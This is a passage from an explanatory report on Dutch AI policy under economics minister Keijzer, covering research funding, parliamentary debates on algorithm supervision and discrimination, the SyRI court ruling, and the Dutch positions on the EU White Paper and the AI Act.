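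TNO combined its applied AI research in a programme called Appl.AI. The programme was worth €9 million a year, including €6 million in extra cabinet funding. Its researchers worked on autonomous systems, such as self-driving vehicles, that can cope with unfamiliar situations, and on AI that people can understand and trust. TNO's AI work with the defence ministry came to €4–5 million a year, but the cabinet had listed €10 million for defence in the action plan. The two figures may cover different activities, but the difference shows how uncertain these totals were.

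The growth fund eventually supported AI in 2021, with an award to AiNed, a multi-year AI investment programme. In a later response to policy recommendations, the Dutch government wrote that several ministries took part in both AiNed and the coalition, working with companies, research institutions and civil society organisations. It expected this to bring outside knowledge into government and, along with other initiatives, to make the state less dependent on private parties.

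### Measuring the results

Keijzer acknowledged in March 2020 that the effects of innovation policy were hard to measure. Even the CPB, the government's economic forecasting agency, found it difficult to say how a euro spent on innovation affected jobs and growth. She offered to discuss with TNO and the Netherlands Enterprise Agency (RVO) how the government could better assess what strong regional clusters such as Eindhoven contribute.

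The cabinet gave an early official account of progress in the AI chapter of its June 2020 strategy update, reporting the coalition's growth, new courses, research funding and work on safeguards. Like the plan's own list of actions, the chapter listed activities and spending rather than their effects.

The update responded to a motion by Verhoeven and Amhaouch, who wanted the government to publish its AI investments every year in a form that parliament could check afterwards. The cabinet still could not say how much of the money in the general schemes went to AI. It reported that 20% of the WBSO's €1.5 billion had gone to ICT innovation in 2019, but that category is much wider than AI. By the end of 2020, RVO was to finish an analysis of the AI projects that the economics ministry's general schemes had funded in 2019.

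In the debate of 4 June, Amhaouch had asked more directly whether the action plan was still on schedule, or whether the Netherlands was falling behind because investment had failed to appear and talent had left. Keijzer responded to the motions and to a question from Buitenweg, but she did not answer Amhaouch's question.

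## What did Keijzer say about AI's risks, supervision and European rules?

Keijzer said that existing law applied to AI and that existing supervisors should enforce it. She explained this in the debate of 12 March 2020, mostly in reply to interruptions. When she reached her folder on ethics, supervision, privacy and discrimination, she told members that she had covered her general position well enough for now and moved on, according to the Tweede Kamer. She left several of their questions on these subjects unanswered.

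### Trust and existing law

Her argument for protecting people was partly economic. A citizen is also a consumer, she said, and will not use a technology he does not trust. The cabinet had made the same argument in the third track of the action plan. It gives an economics ministry a reason to care about discrimination, but it is strongest where people can see what is happening and choose an alternative. People who apply for a benefit cannot go to a competitor, and they may never learn that an algorithm picked them out.

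She also said that whatever is forbidden in the analogue world is forbidden in the digital one. Her most concrete example was glasses with facial recognition. Someone wearing them in the street could look at a stranger, such as a man in the public gallery, and learn his name, hobbies and workplace, and whether he had a family. She said this was not allowed unless he had given express consent under the GDPR.

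Going beyond existing law, Keijzer thought one could discuss whether shops should be allowed to sell such glasses to private individuals at all, because privacy is also a collective interest. She did not propose a ban. She also cited justice minister Grapperhaus, who did not want to reject facial recognition outright because it could help find missing people or criminals.

Verhoeven of D66 had already given examples of how little general principles can achieve. He said that the supermarket chain Jumbo had facial recognition cameras in public space until about a week before the debate, and that the government could still use SyRI, its system for detecting welfare fraud, in Rotterdam and elsewhere until a few weeks before it. He asked how the cabinet would turn words like "explainability" and "fairness" into something concrete, and Keijzer had no specific answer.

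Other members thought privacy law was already too strict. Van Haga, the independent, wanted researchers to work with complete data and to apply privacy safeguards only once a system was in use. Buitenweg of GroenLinks objected that this would let people collect anything, including children's school marks, and test for privacy only at the end.

Wiersma of the VVD asked for a team to help companies such as SkinVision, which needed patient data for a skin cancer application. Keijzer replied that the GDPR has "one big button", consent, and that companies in difficulty could contact her or their sector's organisation. But Wiersma's complaint was that hospitals could make things complicated even when patients were willing to share their data. Keijzer did not agree to set up the team and offered to find out after the meeting what he wanted.

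### The algorithm watchdog

Keijzer's own party, the CDA, disagreed with her about supervision. Amhaouch of the CDA asked what she now thought of the algorithm watchdog that his party and D66 had argued for. He gave examples of algorithms that discriminate against women in recruitment, or that look for fraud mainly among people with a migration background because of where they live. Moorlag said the Labour Party deeply wanted a watchdog, and Selçuk Öztürk of DENK, a party that campaigns against discrimination, wanted one too.

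Keijzer answered that AI had become a general-purpose technology, used in all kinds of sectors. A single watchdog would have to understand every one of them, and the government would need to build a "moloch", a huge and unwieldy organisation. The Netherlands already had many supervisors. The data protection authority oversaw privacy, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights oversaw equal treatment and other rights. She also expected the courts to rule at some point on whether a government decision made with an algorithm met the ordinary requirement to give reasons.

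Her best argument is that someone who checks an algorithm for reading medical scans needs to know medicine, and a new agency would have to hire such people away from existing agencies. But the data protection authority, her own example, already worked across all sectors. Öztürk also pointed out that the Netherlands had set up special supervisors before, such as the one for financial markets, and thought a new field needed its own experts.

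Buitenweg, who had worked at the Institute for Human Rights and still had contacts there, said she was not aware that it really examined algorithms. She asked whether it and the data protection authority looked "under the bonnet". Keijzer replied that people should not let themselves be driven mad, and that the institute would have to study an algorithm if it received a complaint about one. She was arranging a meeting with its chair, Adriana van Dooijeweert, to find out how this worked in practice.

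But Buitenweg said people can only complain about discrimination they know about. A rejected job applicant sees one rejection, while the bias may be visible only across thousands of applications. She asked what a supervisor could do before anyone complained. Keijzer called this an "incredibly interesting discussion" and said she had the same questions. She then brought up the facial recognition glasses, and the chair asked her to move on because time was short.

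In the second round Buitenweg asked again, this time suggesting compulsory certification for high-risk AI. She compared AI with finance, where not knowing how products worked had led to serious trouble. The record has no answer from Keijzer.

Moorlag had raised certification earlier, with Amhaouch. He said the weakness of a watchdog was that it tested afterwards, whereas even an ordinary telephone plug carries a CE mark, the European sign that a product meets safety rules. He suggested voluntary certificates for algorithms, and perhaps compulsory ones in certain cases, which might also reassure companies unsure whether they were complying with the law. Amhaouch was wary of adding new requirements and preferred to start with the values of the people who write the software, but he was willing to consider certification.

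### Öztürk and the SyRI ruling

SyRI (System Risk Indication) linked personal data from different public bodies to flag people who might be committing fraud, such as benefit fraud. On 5 February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind it violated the right to respect for private life. The court accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but found that SyRI was not transparent or verifiable enough and that the law did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting privacy.

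Öztürk asked Keijzer to put every algorithm then in use through a "SyRI test" based on the court's criteria. He asked how many similar systems the government had and whether it would promise not to use technology that nobody could explain or check. He also asked whether the tax office had used algorithms in the childcare benefits affair, in which it had wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters.

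Keijzer did not answer any of these directly. When Öztürk complained that members of the governing parties were getting fuller replies, she agreed with him that discrimination exists in society and therefore also ends up in algorithms. She thought the people who build algorithms needed to be aware of this. She also wanted diverse teams, as Amhaouch did, and organisations that people could turn to if they felt wronged.

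A SyRI test would have gone further by requiring the government to justify each system before anyone complained. It would also have been a large task, since nobody in the debate could say how many systems there were. Keijzer had some excuse, because the tax office and the welfare agencies did not answer to her. In July 2020 the data protection authority confirmed what Öztürk had suspected about childcare benefits, finding that the tax office had used applicants' nationality in a system that automatically marked some applications as risky.

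### Civil society

Buitenweg was disappointed that the Netherlands AI Coalition had thought about involving outsiders only very late, as its representatives had admitted to members in a briefing. She compared this to constructing a building without architects and wanted artists, ethicists and philosophers to take part.

Keijzer replied that the ministry had spoken to people from the humanities for the action plan. That may well be true, but Buitenweg's complaint was about the coalition. A year earlier, in January 2019, the cabinet had itself urged the EU to go a step further and involve society at large. It did so in its *Fiche* (2019), the Dutch government's standard assessment of an EU proposal, in this case a European AI plan.

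Moorlag asked whether Keijzer would consult human rights groups such as Amnesty International. Keijzer listed Aleid Wolfsen, the chair of the data protection authority, whom she had met the week before; Van Dooijeweert, with whom a meeting was planned; and members of the European expert group on AI. Moorlag said he meant non-governmental organisations, and added that "criticism is free advice". Keijzer did not know offhand whether Amnesty had been involved in the plan. She supported looking beyond the "usual suspects" and said that organisations with an opinion always knew how to find her. This left it to those organisations to approach her, whereas her ministry had sought out companies to help write the plan.

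### Following the computer, and jobs

Keijzer also said that people tend to follow a computer program, so a policy of human-centred AI needs behavioural scientists to help ensure that someone weighs the decision and does not just report that "computer says no". Öztürk had compared this tendency to people crossing at a green traffic light even if it should have been red.

This is one of her more useful remarks, because many safeguards depend on a human taking the final decision. If that person nearly always accepts the computer's suggestion, the safeguard offers little protection. Dekker had found a gap in the GDPR for algorithms that only advise an official, and this habit makes that gap more serious.

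Keijzer said much less about work. Verhoeven asked how she thought AI would affect jobs and prosperity in the medium term, and remarked that politicians tend to avoid such distant subjects. Keijzer replied that it was a matter of reading tea leaves and that she could talk about it at length, but not in the time available. She added only that AI had already changed society. It was reasonable not to make a forecast, but a government can prepare for several outcomes without knowing which will happen, and she did not say whether the cabinet was doing so.

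Keijzer said that everyone should be able to benefit, which required digital skills in education. She added that some people would still never keep up with the next technology, and that members of parliament might be among them in 30 or 40 years. For that reason, she said, the government should never do everything digitally.

Advanced AI came up once, when Öztürk mentioned the fear that smart computers could take power, as in the film *The Terminator*, and the hope that machines would do all the work while people went on holiday. He suspected the truth lay somewhere in between. Keijzer did not respond. The risks she herself discussed were privacy, discrimination and people's habit of following the computer.

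### Her case for Europe

Van Haga wanted the Netherlands to stop waiting for the EU. Three weeks earlier the European Commission had published its White Paper on AI, which set out options for new rules, and he called it a meaningless, lethargic story. Keijzer said the action plan already gave the country an ambitious strategy, but she wanted to pursue it with Europe. She believed the Dutch economy was about the sixteenth largest in the world and needed the European market and European knowledge. She also thought other countries were adopting or welcoming the GDPR, and was convinced the same would happen with European rules for other technologies.

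She did not discuss the content of the White Paper. Several ministries agreed on the documents that set out the detailed Dutch positions, so these are better evidence of the cabinet's position than of her personal views.

The cabinet had already responded to two European papers in 2019. In January it supported human-centred AI but wanted room for responsible experiments and no unnecessary legal limits on innovation. In the Dutch government's *Fiche* (2019) of 17 May, it backed the seven requirements of the European expert group, including diverse design teams and more openness about who is responsible for a system. Its one clear objection was to the Commission's wish that developers deal with bias and errors in a dataset before using it to train AI. The cabinet thought it impossible to remove all bias and feared that such a rule would seriously hold back development. It preferred to judge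 sector by sector whether an algorithm's consequences made flaws in the data unacceptable.

### The response to the White Paper

On 20 April, the Dutch government (2020) sent the House a first version of its response to the White Paper. The final version followed in a letter of 12 June (Dutch government, 2020). Both letters came from Keijzer and four colleagues at the justice and interior ministries. In reply to written questions, the cabinet told the Tweede Kamer (2020) that the response also served as the Dutch contribution to the Commission's consultation.

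The Commission proposed strict requirements only for high-risk AI. An application would normally count as high-risk if it belonged to a sector on a fixed list and its use could cause significant risks. The cabinet supported risk-based rules and preferred European rules to national ones. The Dutch government's *Kabinetsappreciatie witboek over Kunstmatige intelligentie* argued that AI crosses borders, that differing national laws would fragment the market, and that a Dutch law might conflict with the free movement of data.

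It doubted the list of sectors, however. Sectors are hard to define, and two similar systems could fall under very different rules because only one was in a listed sector. Companies might also classify their products strategically. The cabinet was leaning towards general legal requirements for all high-risk applications, with extra ones for particular sectors where necessary. Its other wishes included:

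- a narrow, clearly defined law that adds to existing rules and fits existing supervision;
- a "learning approach", in which research and trials first show where problems arise and whether existing law can solve them;
- permission to use sensitive data to prevent discrimination, as Dekker had proposed;
- separate treatment for the police and the intelligence services, in line with their own data protection rules;
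- clarity about what happens to a system that someone has trained on unlawfully obtained data.

The wish to fit in with existing supervisors matches what Keijzer had said in March. In the English version of its *Government assessment of White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, the Dutch cabinet also wrote that the issue was whether the standards were effective in practice, not the standards themselves. This is close to Buitenweg's objection.

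The cabinet was more open about gaps in the law than Keijzer had been in the debate. It wrote that the GDPR's safeguards may be missing when a system uses no personal data, even though the system can still harm people. For systems that do use personal data, it repeated Dekker's criticism that the GDPR was not tailored closely enough. It also found that how equal treatment law applied to AI was sometimes unclear. If the cabinet was right, saying that the same rules apply online and offline is not enough, because some of the rules do not fit.

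The cabinet was more cautious than the Commission about regulating facial recognition. The Commission wanted to treat all remote biometric identification as high-risk, while the cabinet first wanted to establish which applications really carried such a risk. It supported a broad public debate on the subject, and Keijzer had ended her example of the glasses on roughly the same point.

### The position of the fourteen countries

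Keijzer signed two joint statements with other EU countries in 2020. The D9+, a group of digitally advanced countries, issued the first, *Responsible AI enabling the economy towards a post COVID-19 world* (2020), on 22 June. Its ten signatories wanted a single market for AI and a balance between limiting risks and developing new solutions, and they said they would seek a joint position with other countries.

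That position followed in October, when Keijzer signed *Innovative and Trustworthy AI*, a paper by Denmark and 13 other EU member states, for the Netherlands. The signatories supported a risk-based European framework, but wanted high-risk AI to be "the exception rather than the rule". They wanted regulators to consider both how serious a harm would be and how likely it was. They said new requirements should not overlap with existing ones, and that the EU should also use self-regulation, technical standards and a voluntary label for trustworthy AI.

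Like the Dutch cabinet in June, Denmark and 13 other EU member states thought that sector and application alone were a poor measure of risk. The cabinet had worried mainly that dangerous systems would escape the rules because of their sector, whereas the fourteen countries worried that the method would label too much AI as a serious risk. Both problems can occur at once, but the October text puts more weight on avoiding burdens for companies.

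The voluntary label resembles the milder half of Moorlag's proposal. Companies that are already careful have a good reason to apply for one, but a label does much less about a company or public body that does not want anyone to examine its algorithm, which was Buitenweg's concern.

### The AI Act and later supervision

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and the cabinet sent its first assessment, the Dutch government's *Fiche* (2021), to the Tweede Kamer on 31 May. The economics ministry had led on the European AI papers in 2019, but this time it shared responsibility with the justice ministry and others, according to *Fiche 2*, the separate edition of the same assessment. Ministers later reminded the Tweede Kamer that the cabinet had questions about whether organisations could work with the draft's system in practice.

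Members sent Keijzer their questions about the assessment on 10 September 2021. Rutte dismissed her fifteen days later, and other members of the cabinet answered on 15 October, according to the Tweede Kamer (2021). Her part in the Dutch position on the AI Act therefore ended early in the negotiations.

The next cabinet paid more attention to the supervision of algorithms. In October 2022 the Dutch government (2022) responded to the study of AI and public values that the action plan had announced, and sent the House a separate letter on public control of algorithms. In January 2023 the data protection authority began coordinating algorithm supervision. It looks for risks that cut across sectors and helps other supervisors work together, but they keep their own powers. This is less than the watchdog the CDA and D66 had wanted, but it gives one body the job of looking at algorithms as such,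 which Keijzer had not thought necessary in 2020.

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, supports her position on one point, because it relies heavily on existing authorities. Those that already supervise products such as medical devices or machinery normally also supervise the AI in them, and financial supervisors normally supervise the AI that banks use. In November 2024 the data protection authority and the Dutch inspectorate for digital infrastructure advised the cabinet to organise national supervision along these lines, with the two of them coordinating.

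The law is closer to Moorlag and Buitenweg's position on advance checks. It requires providers of high-risk AI to assess their systems and give them a CE mark, like the one on Moorlag's telephone plug, before putting them on the market. In many cases the provider may do this assessment itself, so a mark does not always mean that an outsider has examined the system.
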